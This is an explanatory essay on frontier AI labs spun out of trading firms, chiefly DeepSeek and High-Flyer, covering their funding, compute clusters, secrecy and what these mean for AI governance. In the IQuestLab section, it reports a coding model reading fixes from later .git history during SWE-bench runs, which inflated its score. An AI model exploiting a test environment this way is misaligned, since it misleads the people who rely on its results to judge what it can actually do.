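# Frontier AI research inside proprietary trading firms and what it means for safety

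## Trading firms and the AI labs they have produced

Some firms that trade in financial markets also run artificial intelligence labs. Most of these labs work for the trading desk, but a few have built general-purpose models, which learn from broad data and handle many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT. The best-known of these few is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the investment firm High-Flyer and in January 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones then on sale. DeepSeek took no money from outside investors until June 2026. This history matters for AI safety because several proposals for governing AI rely on investors, customers and lenders to restrain a careless lab, and a lab funded by its founder's trading profits seems able to ignore them. Whether it could depends a good deal on the kind of firm that owns it and the kind of lab it is.

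### How the parent firms earn their money

A proprietary trading firm trades with its owners' money and keeps the profit or loss. Much of the business is market making, in which a firm continuously offers to both buy and sell. For example, it might offer to buy a share at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01, earning two cents whenever one trader sells to it and another buys from it. The firm can lose money if the price falls while it holds the share, so even a slightly better forecast of the next few seconds or hours is worth a lot. Other firms bet on their forecasts without quoting prices.

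Proprietary trading firms earn thin margins on enormous volumes. XTX Markets (2024), a London firm with a little over 200 employees, said it traded more than $250 billion a day. At that volume, a profit margin of one thousandth of one percent would earn $2.5 million a day. Jane Street, a much larger firm in New York, made $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, according to the Chinese technology writer 桦林舞王 (2026) in *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic 爆赚50倍*.

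A quantitative fund also trades by mathematical models, but usually with clients' money as well as its own. The clients keep most of the gains and bear the losses on their share, and the firm earns most of its income from fees. In Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026), an outside fund manager estimates High-Flyer's income by assuming typical terms of 1% of assets a year plus 20% of the gains. High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025. On those terms, 100 yuan of client money would have earned the firm about 12 yuan, while 100 yuan of its own money would have earned it nearly 57. In a bad year, the firm's own capital shrinks with the market, while a client's loss costs it only the performance fee until the client leaves.

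Either kind of firm can be a trading parent, that is, the firm that founds an AI lab or pays for it.

### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Engineers begin building one with pre-training, in which they run trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) through a neural network that predicts each next token. After every batch, the training program adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to reduce the prediction errors. Then, in post-training, people or automatic graders score the model's answers, and the program adjusts the parameters again to make high-scoring answers more likely.

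Researchers count the computing work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a common rule of thumb puts pre-training at

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That fits an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, reported in WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, that DeepSeek needed a tenth of the compute of the comparable Llama model.

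The final training run is only part of the cost, though. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, told the reporter 于 (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that copying a published method takes only a few runs. Research takes more compute and more capable people, he said, because it means trying many things and comparing them.

Market models learn from financial data and produce price forecasts or trading orders. They cannot write an essay or help anyone break into a computer network, so they do not pose most of the dangers discussed in frontier AI governance. Liang also told Yu that a firm doing purely quantitative investing would need only a few graphics chips, but XTX had about 20,000 for its trading research in early 2024. A trading firm's large computing cluster is therefore poor evidence that the firm is building general-purpose AI.

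### Four tests for an incubated lab

An incubated lab is an AI research group that a trading parent started, staffed or funded, whether or not the group later became a separate company. The definition covers both DeepSeek and a dozen researchers forecasting bond prices in the parent's own building, so it helps to ask four questions about each lab.

Four questions help describe an AI lab produced by a trading firm: who funds it, whether it builds general-purpose models, whether it is a separate company, and whether anyone outside uses its models. A lab funded entirely by its trading parent has no outside capital, meaning money from investors or lenders other than the founders and the parent, so nobody outside can threaten to withhold funding. Unlike a department, a separate company can sell its own shares and outlive its parent. A lab that keeps its models for internal use has no customers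 to lose, and outsiders cannot examine what it has made.

| Lab | Who pays | General-purpose models? | Separate company? | Outside users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer; outside investors too since June 2026 | Yes | Yes, since 2023 | Yes |
| IQuestLab | Ubiquant, a Chinese quantitative fund | Yes, with a specialty in code | Unclear | Yes |
| XTY Labs | XTX Markets | No | No, a division | No |
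| Hudson River Trading's AI group | Hudson River Trading, a New York trading firm | No, mostly market models | No | No |
| Optiver AI Lab | Optiver, a Dutch trading firm | Unclear | Unclear; apart from core trading | None known |
| D. E. Shaw Research | David E. Shaw, founder of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw | No, scientific simulation | Yes | Some academic scientists |

### DeepSeek leaves High-Flyer, on paper

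Liang and two university classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008 and set up High-Flyer in 2015. None of them had worked at a trading institution or abroad, which was unusual among the founders of Chinese quantitative funds. They tried machine learning in 2016 and built it into the firm's products in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund*. The firm added an AI company in 2019 and then two supercomputers. WIRED reports that DeepSeek began as Fire-Flyer, the firm's deep-learning research branch.

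DeepSeek separated from High-Flyer in steps, so sources disagree about its founding date. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would go beyond investing and "explore the essence of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human ability in every area) (Fortune, 2025). In May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. The company was registered in Hangzhou in July, according to the Chinese business commentary account 秦朔朋友圈 in *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026).

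Liang said he set up a new company because large models had no direct connection with finance. He told 于 that DeepSeek would do research and leave applications to others. But it relied on High-Flyer for nearly everything, including research money, computing power and, while it was short of people, staff. In the same interview Liang called High-Flyer "one of our funders" and mentioned talks with venture capital firms. Either he or they had been reluctant, because the firms wanted products soon and a way to cash out. The talks don't seem to have led to any investment. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a later interview with him, described the lab as fully funded by High-Flyer, with no plans to raise money.

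DeepSeek is better described as High-Flyer's sister company than as its subsidiary. Wallstreetcn's *That quantitative big shot who hoarded tens of thousands of chips* (2024) pointed out that DeepSeek was another company started by Liang, who controlled the fund, though observers had taken it for a peripheral unit of the fund. Liang still owned a majority of both companies as of January 2026, according to Bloomberg.

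The same people were still shareholders after DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The Chinese investment outlet 投资界 traced the ownership in *梁文锋带飞同学* (2026). A company called Ningbo Cheng'en owns 60.19% of DeepSeek. A second company, which holds shares on behalf of senior people at High-Flyer and DeepSeek, owns 49.80% of Ningbo Cheng'en, or about 30% of DeepSeek. Through this second company, three High-Flyer veterans who were Liang's fellow students at Zhejiang University own about 9.5% of DeepSeek. The 2023 separation therefore made DeepSeek independent of High-Flyer only in the sense that it became a separate legal entity with its own purpose, while the owners and much of the know-how stayed the same.

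DeepSeek clearly meets the other two tests. It released its first open general language model in November 2023, according to Caixin's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025). Its reasoning model, R1, followed on 20 January 2025 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters and run the model. WIRED reported that in DeepSeek's own paper, R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. By then OpenAI had announced, but not released, a stronger successor, o3. R1 can fairly be described as near the frontier of its time, and no other lab from a trading firm has matched that across so wide a range of tasks.

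### How much of High-Flyer's money is its own

High-Flyer is not quite a "proprietary" source of AI funding, though it often appears in discussions of the subject, because it developed as a manager of clients' money. By 2021 it held more than 90 billion yuan. That December, after record losses at some of its funds, it wrote to investors, "We feel deeply guilty." It stopped accepting new money. Three months later its head of marketing advised clients who could not tolerate large swings to withdraw their money. In 2023 Liang told Yu that the fund no longer raised much money from the public.

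High-Flyer still had some outside clients in late 2024. Bloomberg's *Top China Quant Winds Down Strategy Pummeled by Market Rally* (2024) reported that in October the firm told its investors it was closing its market-neutral products, which pair bets on rising shares with bets against the market. Two months later, Wallstreetcn stated that High-Flyer both managed assets for others and invested for itself.

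The split between the two is much harder to determine. Bloomberg put the total at more than 50 billion yuan in October 2024 and around 60 billion in January 2025. Between those reports, sources close to the firm told Wallstreetcn it was only 20 to 30 billion. The low figure may count only client money while the high ones count everything, in which case clients owned somewhere between a third and three fifths of the total at the end of 2024. This is a guess, because Wallstreetcn did not say what its figure left out, and its sources may have been wrong.

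Later reports do not settle how much of the money High-Flyer manages is its own. The total was above 70 billion yuan in January 2026, and by July industry estimates ran as high as 140 billion. The financial journalist 徐 (2026), in *从梁文锋到王琛*, wrote that such totals may mix client money with the firm's own and that of affiliates, and that outsiders have long believed that High-Flyer's own share is quite high, but gave no percentage. In July, 194 funds belonging to High-Flyer's two management companies applied for shares in the stock-market listing of the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to 东方财富网's *旗下近两百只基金申购 梁文锋打新长鑫科技* (2026). The number of funds is little evidence of whose money they hold, because a firm and its staff can own units in their own funds.

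High-Flyer is best classed as a quantitative fund that has moved a long way towards proprietary trading since 2021, though nobody has published how much of its capital still belongs to clients. It funds DeepSeek from the fees those clients pay and from earnings on its own holdings, not from clients' capital. A client who dislikes what DeepSeek is doing can reduce the fees by withdrawing from the fund, but has no vote in the lab.

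### IQuestLab and the score that came down

Ubiquant, founded in 2012, is a client-money fund that manages about 80 billion yuan for institutions and more than 20,000 wealthy individuals, according to its website. Ubiquant and High-Flyer are the only trading firms behind well-known general-purpose models. By early 2025, Caixin was describing Ubiquant as a serious entrant in AI. That February, Ubiquant researchers co-authored a paper on reproducing R1's training method, in which a model practises logic problems and is rewarded according to fixed rules.

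In January 2026 Ubiquant's AI group, IQuestLab, released IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of coding models. IQuestLab published the weights, including checkpoints from successive stages of training, which most developers do not release. The release drew attention for a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model receives a copy of the project as it stood when someone reported the fault and must write a fix that passes tests it does not see.

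IQuestLab first tested its model in outdated versions of the test environment that still contained each project's later history, according to the technology site aicybr in *IQuest-Coder-V1*. Software projects keep their full history in a folder called .git, and because the test uses old faults, that history can contain the repair a programmer eventually made. The model could look up these repairs, and in some runs it did. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents how that group runs the benchmark, describes deleting everything later than the original fault report to prevent this. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

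The drop of 5.2 points means the model solved 26 fewer of the 500 problems. The error was probably an honest mistake, since a lab that meant to cheat would have been foolish to publish the step-by-step records of its test runs, which let outsiders trace the fault. A commenter on the forum Hacker News also cited IQuestLab's publication of these records as a reason to assume an oversight by people new to benchmarking.

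The corrected figure is still strong. In IQuestLab's own comparison, it is a point below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and practically level with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (76.3%). By then, Anthropic was already selling a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. The result also comes from only one benchmark in one field, and aicybr warned that IQuestLab's models may owe part of their scores to optimisation for the tests. IQuestLab came close to the frontier in programming, but there is no comparable evidence that it did so in general.

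### Labs that stay close to the trading desk

The other labs have not come near the frontier of general-purpose AI, and most have not tried. XTX Markets set up XTY Labs in New York in February 2024 under Atlas Wang, a machine-learning professor from the University of Texas. It offers researchers contracts of six to twelve months, and the best can move on to the firm's core trading team in London. According to the announcement, the lab's purpose is to get successful models into the market quickly and improve XTX's trading. Hudson River Trading's AI group is similar. By the four tests, these are research departments despite their names, and a model that leaked from one of them would mainly hurt the firm that made it.

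Optiver is harder to place. eFinancialCareers' *Electronic trading giant Optiver is building out a new AI Lab* (2026) reported that the firm has opened an AI Lab in Shanghai and is building a second team in New York. In its job advertisements, Optiver promises that the lab will "operate independently from our core trading operations" and work on "complex problems", but it does not name the problems. Its hires do not settle the matter either. One founding member was previously a deep-learning researcher at a rival trading firm, while the head of research in New York has worked at Google and Shopify as well as at hedge funds. High-Flyer's research branch might have looked similar from outside in 2020, but so would many groups that only ever built market models.

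Trading money has also funded science. David Shaw made a fortune with the hedge fund D. E. Shaw and in the early 2000s turned to D. E. Shaw Research, which designs special-purpose Anton supercomputers to simulate how proteins move. His example shows that a trader's fortune can support decades of expensive research unrelated to markets, but it doesn't show that such research tends towards general-purpose AI. Some Chinese funds have made smaller ventures of this kind. Caixin mentions Renaissance Era, which works with research institutions on biomedicine, and Baiont, which develops AI for local businesses. According to Caixin, much of this work is post-training, in which a firm adapts an existing model to a special field for far less than it costs to pre-train a new one.

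### Buying shares in a lab

A trading firm can also get into AI by buying a stake in a lab it did not create. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, invested about $500 million in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Both collapsed that November, and the shares passed to the bankruptcy estate. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell about two thirds of them to a group of institutions for $884 million. 桦林舞王 reports that Jane Street was the second-largest buyer, paying nearly $100 million for about 3.33 million shares, or about $30 each.

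The price implied a value of roughly $16.6 billion for Anthropic as a whole. After a funding round in May 2026 the figure was $965 billion, and 桦林舞王 puts Jane Street's paper gain at more than fifty times its money. (The ratio of the two valuations is 58, but Anthropic issued new shares in between, so the gain on each share must be smaller.)

Jane Street did not incubate Anthropic. It did not found the company or lend it staff, and Anthropic had other investors and a business of its own. The 2024 purchase put no new money into Anthropic's research, since the $100 million went to the FTX estate and then to the exchange's creditors. 桦林舞王 may be right that the purchase was strategic, in that better models from Anthropic would improve Jane Street's trading and the profits could then go back into AI.

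## Computing power bought for trading and reused for AI research

In 2026 Jane Street committed about $19 billion to renting computing power for its own models, almost two hundred times the nearly $100 million it paid for its Anthropic shares. These are market models, but the same chips could train a language model, and High-Flyer has already switched from one to the other.

### From market models to language models

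A trading firm trains a market model much as an AI lab pre-trains a language model, but on years of price records rather than text. Most of the computing is multiplication of large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are good at this because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and they work the same way whether the numbers represent share prices or words.

The firm soon wants a lot of chips. Its researchers try many designs and keep few, and it has to retrain finished models because they get worse as markets change. Ron Minsky, who co-heads technology at Jane Street, made both points in a May 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, notes by the blogger songkwwwwwww.

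A firm with thousands of chips also needs engineers who can connect them, supply them with data, split one training job among them and find the ones that have failed. Little of that work involves finance. Once a firm has the staff and the software, it can start working on language models without a new building or, at first, many new chips. Managers give part of the cluster to a new research group, and engineers adapt the software to models too big for one chip. The firm still has to find training text and people who know how to use it.

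### Fire-Flyer 2

The best-documented case is Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that High-Flyer built in 2021 and DeepSeek later used. At the time, the A100 was Nvidia's best chip for training neural networks. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the cluster's design in detail.

Nvidia sold the A100 in two forms. Its own DGX-A100 server connected eight chips through NVLink, a fast data connection. It also sold the A100 as a card for the standard PCIe slot in an ordinary server, which was cheaper but left the chips with slower links to one another. High-Flyer bought the cards, which made sense in 2021 because most popular models had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory.

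The engineers also economised on the network. Each of the roughly 1,250 servers holds eight chips and has one network adapter, compared with nine adapters in a DGX server. The engineers split the cluster into two zones of about 600 servers, with only a few links between them, and the scheduling software lets at most one job run across both. This layout needed 122 network switches, compared with 1,320 for a DGX cluster of that size, by their count.

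Slow links are a problem because chips that train a model together have to keep its parameters in sync. In the most common arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model, processes different examples and calculates how the parameters should change. The cluster then adds up these changes, called gradients, and sends the total back to every chip. Nvidia's software for this step passes data from GPU to GPU, and on Fire-Flyer 2 it transferred only 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second between servers.

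High-Flyer's replacement, HFReduce, adds gradients on the servers' CPUs. Each GPU copies its gradients into the server's main memory, where the CPU sums the eight sets. The servers then combine their sums over the network and copy the result back to the GPUs. HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second, and the GPUs could keep calculating while it ran. It halved the training time of VGG16, an image-recognition model, compared with the standard software.

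Two more pieces of software made the cluster easy to share. The 3FS file system spreads the training data over 180 storage servers that any machine in the cluster can read. Together, the servers deliver eight terabytes per second. The HAI Platform schedules the jobs. To free machines for other work, it signals a running job to save its progress and stop, and the job later resumes from the same point. An and colleagues credit the platform with helping to reach 99% utilisation, which presumably means that nearly every chip had a job. A firm with two kinds of research could use such a system to move chips between them from hour to hour.

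The reported savings are large. On plain matrix multiplication, each card ran at about 83% of the speed of a DGX chip. A server cost 60% as much as its DGX equivalent and drew about 40% less power, at 2,500 watts instead of 4,200. With the network included, the whole cluster cost about half as much as the DGX equivalent. Because the cards are slower, the savings for the same amount of computing are smaller, about 39% in cost and 28% in energy.

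These figures compare a cluster that the engineers built with one that they only priced. The power measurements come from training ResNet, another image model, and the costs leave out the salaries of the several dozen developers who wrote the software. An and colleagues say those salaries are a fraction of what the servers cost, which is plausible for 10,000 chips but would not be for a few hundred.

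Language models then outgrew the design. A large model doesn't fit on a single chip, so it has to be split across several that constantly exchange data. The engineers later added NVLink bridges between pairs of chips. In a test with LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, going from 64 chips to 512 cut the time for each training step from 64.1 seconds to 9.7. The paper gives the scaling efficiency as 91%, but the timings work out at 82%. Faults in the bridges made up 43% of the GPU errors logged over a year. The engineers describe the result as adequate for early language models, and their next design gives every chip its own network adapter.

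The paper's acknowledgements thank colleagues at both DeepSeek and High-Flyer for four years of joint work, and add that the cluster now trains DeepSeek's language models. Liang is a co-author. The paper does not give trading's share of the cluster, or whether the trading firm's or the lab's jobs had priority when both needed it. The models it reports timings for are all image or language models.

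High-Flyer and DeepSeek seem to have shared newer chips too. The chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that the two used the same GPUs for trading, research, training and serving models to users. They estimated the total at around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and weaker versions made for China. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek had fewer than that available for its own work, though people often quote the total as DeepSeek's alone.

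### How much training the chips could do

The computing work that a cluster can put into one training run is

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. An A100's peak is 312 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 of them deliver

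10,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 40% figure is realistic for this cluster. In the LLaMA-13B test, 512 chips each performed about 131 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 42% of peak, if the paper's batch size counts whole text sequences, as is usual. A run on all 10,000 chips would probably reach a lower percentage because it would have to send data between the zones and would have more breakdowns.

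The H100, which succeeded the A100, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second. Under the same assumptions, 100,000 of them would deliver about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares these totals with those of some well-known training runs. The figures for xAI's Grok models come from Epoch AI, as republished on the web page *Power & grid demand*.

| Training run or cluster | FLOP |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
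| **10,000 A100s for 90 days** | **1 × 10²⁵** |
| Largest Llama 3.1 model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| **25,000 H100s for 90 days** | **7.7 × 10²⁵** |
| **100,000 H100s for 90 days** | **3.1 × 10²⁶** |
| Grok 3 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Fire-Flyer 2 would have needed about a month to do the arithmetic for training V3, although DeepSeek used newer chips for that model, and nearly a year for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The 100,000 H100s could match the computation used to train Grok 3. They would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after about a month, the level at which some laws classify a model as a frontier model.

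### What trading firms hold in 2026

XTX Markets gives the most exact count, reporting over 25,000 GPUs and 650 petabytes of storage in its research cluster (XTX Markets, 2025). In October 2026 McMurray, in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, found the firm still advertising "over 25,000 GPUs", but with an exabyte of storage, about 50% more. XTX is still expanding, so it has probably stopped updating the chip count. It has planned to spend more than €1 billion on a site in Kajaani, Finland, where the first building provides 22.5 megawatts for computing hardware. Work on a third building was due to start in summer 2026, according to DCD's *XTX Markets taps YIT to build third Finnish data center* (2026). XTX doesn't identify the chips, but over a 90-day run 25,000 A100s would give 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the same number of H100s about three times that.

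Jane Street is buying on a larger scale. It has tens of thousands of GPUs, and Minsky expects it to have hundreds of thousands before long. One of its Texas data centres holds 4,032, according to Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center*. Two contracts with cloud companies, which rent out chips in their own data centres, total about $19 billion. CoreWeave (2026) announced in April that Jane Street had committed about $6 billion to its services and bought $1 billion of its shares. The second contract, with Crusoe, runs for five years and is worth around $13 billion, according to Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

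The firm also wants its own data centre. In June it was in early talks to add 100 to 200 megawatts, 杨 reported in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, citing Bloomberg. It planned to use the site to train internal models for tasks such as predicting asset prices. In August it took a 15-year lease on a data centre in Oklahoma, according to Butcher (2026) in *Millennium & Point72 adding data centre expertise*.

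Hudson River Trading doesn't publish a chip count and says only that its fleet is "larger than most national labs". It became a CoreWeave customer in March 2026 (Faridi, 2026, *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure*). In August it signed a multi-year contract worth several billion dollars. It also rents from Lambda, Google and Amazon, and trains models in a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain, where the chips are cooled by fjord water. Other trading firms do much the same on a smaller or less visible scale. IMC has run clusters at CoreWeave since 2025, Jump Trading has three research data centres, and Citadel Securities rents Google's own AI chips.

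The AI labs have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, equal to about 1.1 million H100s. Fire-Flyer 2's 10,000 A100s equal about 3,200 H100s.

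By these estimates, Colossus 2 and Abilene each provide the equivalent of about 1,200 H100s per megawatt. At that density, Jane Street's new data centre could run the equivalent of 120,000 to 240,000 H100s on 100 to 200 megawatts, if all the power went to computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest data centre passed the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. Jane Street's data centre would therefore have been among the largest in the world in early 2025, but it will be mid-sized by the time it opens.

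Jane Street could still train a model on the scale of Grok 3 there if it devoted the whole site to the job for about three months. The run would use roughly thirty times as much compute as Fire-Flyer 2 could have supplied in the same time, but it would not put the firm at the frontier of late 2026.

### Whether a trading firm could use its chips this way

There is a good case that these comparisons mean little, because a market model is a different kind of thing from a language model. Minsky gave many of the reasons in the interview. An AI lab, he said, trains one general model to do everything, while Jane Street trains many specialised ones. Market data arrives in enormous volumes with very little information in each byte, so the models are fairly small and the engineers' main difficulty is loading data fast enough. A language-model lab has to worry more about how quickly its chips can exchange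 parts of one huge model. A firm also cannot teach a model to write by training it on price quotes, even petabytes of them.

Speed also limits which models a firm can use for trading. For some trades, Jane Street has to respond to a message from an exchange in under 100 nanoseconds, so it uses specialised circuits running very simple models. An advanced language model might be a million times slower, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. In the same piece, Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading says that language models can predict prices a minute ahead but take too long for the firm to profit from the prediction.

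This second point applies to only part of the computing. Jane Street also makes trades it can consider for hours or days, and it uses large models for those. It can train them far from any exchange, in the same sort of data center an AI lab would use.

Some descriptions of the firms make them sound closer to AI labs than they are. McMurray and Blockworks both write that trading firms train their own large language models, but Blockworks describes the models' purpose as predicting prices. A CoreWeave executive said that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab", but he is in charge of the company's revenue and was announcing a $6 billion sale. In the same announcement, Jane Street talked about research in financial markets and training models on "noisy data".

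The objection is right about what these firms do now, but it is a weaker guide to what they could do in a few years. It would have applied equally to High-Flyer in 2021, because Fire-Flyer 2's designers had small models in mind and chose cheap cards to suit them. Yet DeepSeek released a language model in November 2023.

A firm that made the change today would start with better hardware. Jane Street's Texas data centre has 72 GPUs in each rack, and Hudson River Trading's new contract includes Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 linked chips. CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) describes the equipment as built for training AI models at large scale. Jane Street is also looking for researchers who have pre-trained language models, which would bring in some of the skills needed.

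Having to give up trading research may hold these firms back more than technical difficulty does. Jane Street has no idle cluster. Minsky said that many of its ideas and experiments were already short of computing power, and it uses any spare capacity to retrain models and test strategies on past data. If it used a data centre for a language model for three months, its trading researchers would lose access to that computing power. Liang was willing to accept that kind of loss, and so far few other owners of trading firms have been.

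### Why outsiders lose track of the chips

Liang began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, according to Fortune, which cites the Financial Times. People who knew him took it for an odd hobby. One business partner recalled him talking about a 10,000-chip cluster and said, "We didn't take him seriously." High-Flyer bought its A100s before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China in late August 2022, so it broke no export rule. The controls applied to new shipments, and High-Flyer kept the chips it had. By 2023, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, according to 于, who cites a Chinese business magazine. Apart from High-Flyer, those named were big technology companies.

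Export checks apply to sales, when officials can ask who is buying, what they are buying and what they say it is for. When High-Flyer switched its cluster to language models, it bought and shipped nothing that would have prompted a new check, except perhaps some NVLink bridges. The change would also have been hard to detect from outside the building, because a busy GPU uses electricity and gives off heat whatever it is training.

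The operator can easily tell the difference from its scheduling records, which would show many small jobs giving way to one that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. If the chips are rented, the cloud supplier may be able to see part of this pattern and could put pressure on the firm. A firm that owns its data centre can keep the records to itself.

Outside researchers track computing power mostly by finding large buildings. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company announcements. It generally includes sites that will reach about 100 megawatts when finished, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and it warns that smaller sites are harder to find. Fire-Flyer 2 drew only a little over three megawatts. Jane Street's planned data centre would be large enough to include, but finding a building does not show who uses it or for what. Epoch AI's data lists no user for CoreWeave's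 sites in Denton, Texas, and Marble, North Carolina, and the operator of a large site can divide it among many customers.

As a result, outsiders' estimates of a firm's computing power can be badly wrong. eFinancialCareers once suggested that Jane Street might have 5,000 GPUs, but a year later the firm was advertising for researchers to work with "tens of thousands". Some of the difference must be growth, but outsiders can't tell how much.

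Liang may already have had general AI research in mind when he bought the chips, in which case High-Flyer changed its plans less sharply than this account suggests. He told his partners that he wanted the cluster to train his own models, and he later said that purely quantitative investing needs only a few GPUs. An inspector in 2021 would have struggled to establish that intention, because High-Flyer did use deep learning in its trading and could truthfully have given that as the reason for the purchase.

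## What trading firms keep secret and what their labs publish

High-Flyer's engineers have published details of their computing cluster, down to the number of network switches, but the firm has not published the trading models that ran on it. Similarly, other trading firms advertise their chips and give away software tools but say almost nothing about how they predict prices. If a lab incubated by a trading firm is as secretive about its models, outsiders may have no chance to prepare for a dangerous one, because they won't know it exists.

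### Why a good trade stops paying

Suppose a firm's researchers notice that an option is selling for ten cents less than it will be worth tomorrow. The firm buys, which pushes the price up. Assume that the price rises by one cent for every thousand options anyone buys and, for simplicity, that all buyers pay the final price. The firm then earns the most by buying 5,000 options. This raises the price by five cents, leaving a profit of five cents per option, or $250 in total.

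Now a rival finds the same pattern. If each firm does the best it can given what the other buys, each buys about 3,333 options and earns about $111. In general, with a gap of g, a price rise of k per option and N firms in the trade,

profit per firm = g² ÷ (k × (N + 1)²).

One rival therefore cuts the first firm's profit by 56%, and nine rivals cut it by 97%. The first firm also paid for the research, a cost that a rival can avoid by hiring someone who already knows the answer.

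Jane Street made both complaints in 2024, when it sued the hedge fund Millennium and two of its own former traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood. According to Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024), the firm had been studying one market since 2018, and in 2023 it made expensive trades there just to learn how it behaved. The team grew from five people to about twenty-five. Both traders resigned in February 2024 to join Millennium, and Jane Street said its profits from the strategy fell by half in March.

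A fall of one half roughly matches the simple model's prediction for a single equal competitor, but the defendants' figures don't fit the model. In it, a rival gains most of what the first firm loses, unless the rival trades so heavily that it ruins its own profit too. Jane Street blamed the two men for more than $150 million in lost profit, while Schadewald said they had earned Millennium only about $4 million by mid-April (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024) adds the defence's claim that Jane Street's team had record results in the months after the traders left. The two sides settled that December on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on whether a leak had caused the losses.

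### How firms protect their methods

The basic tool is a confidentiality agreement, which everyone at Jane Street has to sign. Schadewald's agreement covered the firm's algorithms, the products it traded, how much it earned and anything else about its business that outsiders did not generally know, including what existed only in his memory. It bound him for as long as the information stayed confidential, and it gave Jane Street ownership of whatever he developed with the firm's resources. If an AI researcher signed the same terms, a general-purpose model trained on the firm's cluster would belong to the firm, and the researcher could not tell a later employer how to build another.

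Firms also keep secrets from their own staff. Jane Street limits access to sensitive data and strategies with passwords and encryption. According to the complaint, Schadewald suggested going further and removing the strategy's profits from the firm's internal records, because numbers that large might attract attention.

Many trading firms use non-compete clauses, which bar a leaver from working for a rival for a set period. The firm often pays the person not to work during that period, which is called garden leave. The delay protects the firm because trading patterns go stale, so someone who has been away for a year knows only what worked a year ago. Jane Street doesn't usually ask for non-competes, and says this is part of its collaborative culture. Instead, it paid both departing traders to reaffirm their confidentiality agreements, and Spottiswood had to tell the firm if he took another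 job in finance.

When all this fails, a firm can sue, but a lawsuit can expose the secret it is meant to protect. Jane Street sued former traders over a trading strategy, and said it had never before sued a former employee. It blacked out the details in its court papers, but at a hearing in April it came out by accident that the strategy involved options in India and had made $1 billion (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The judge refused to stop the traders from using the strategy while the case went on, and in May he ordered Jane Street to "put up and identify your trade secret" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

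According to The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets*, the publicity also drew the attention of India's market regulator. In July 2025 the regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating a share index, temporarily barred it from the market and ordered it to put the disputed profits in escrow. Jane Street denied any manipulation. If the regulator is right, Jane Street's secrecy hid harm to other traders as well as protecting a valuable method.

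### Three kinds of secrecy

An AI lab can keep secret its methods, what its models can do, and the risks and incidents involving them. Methods are how the lab built a model, including the design, code and training data. Risks and incidents include the harm a model might cause, the results of the lab's own tests for it, and anything that has already gone wrong.

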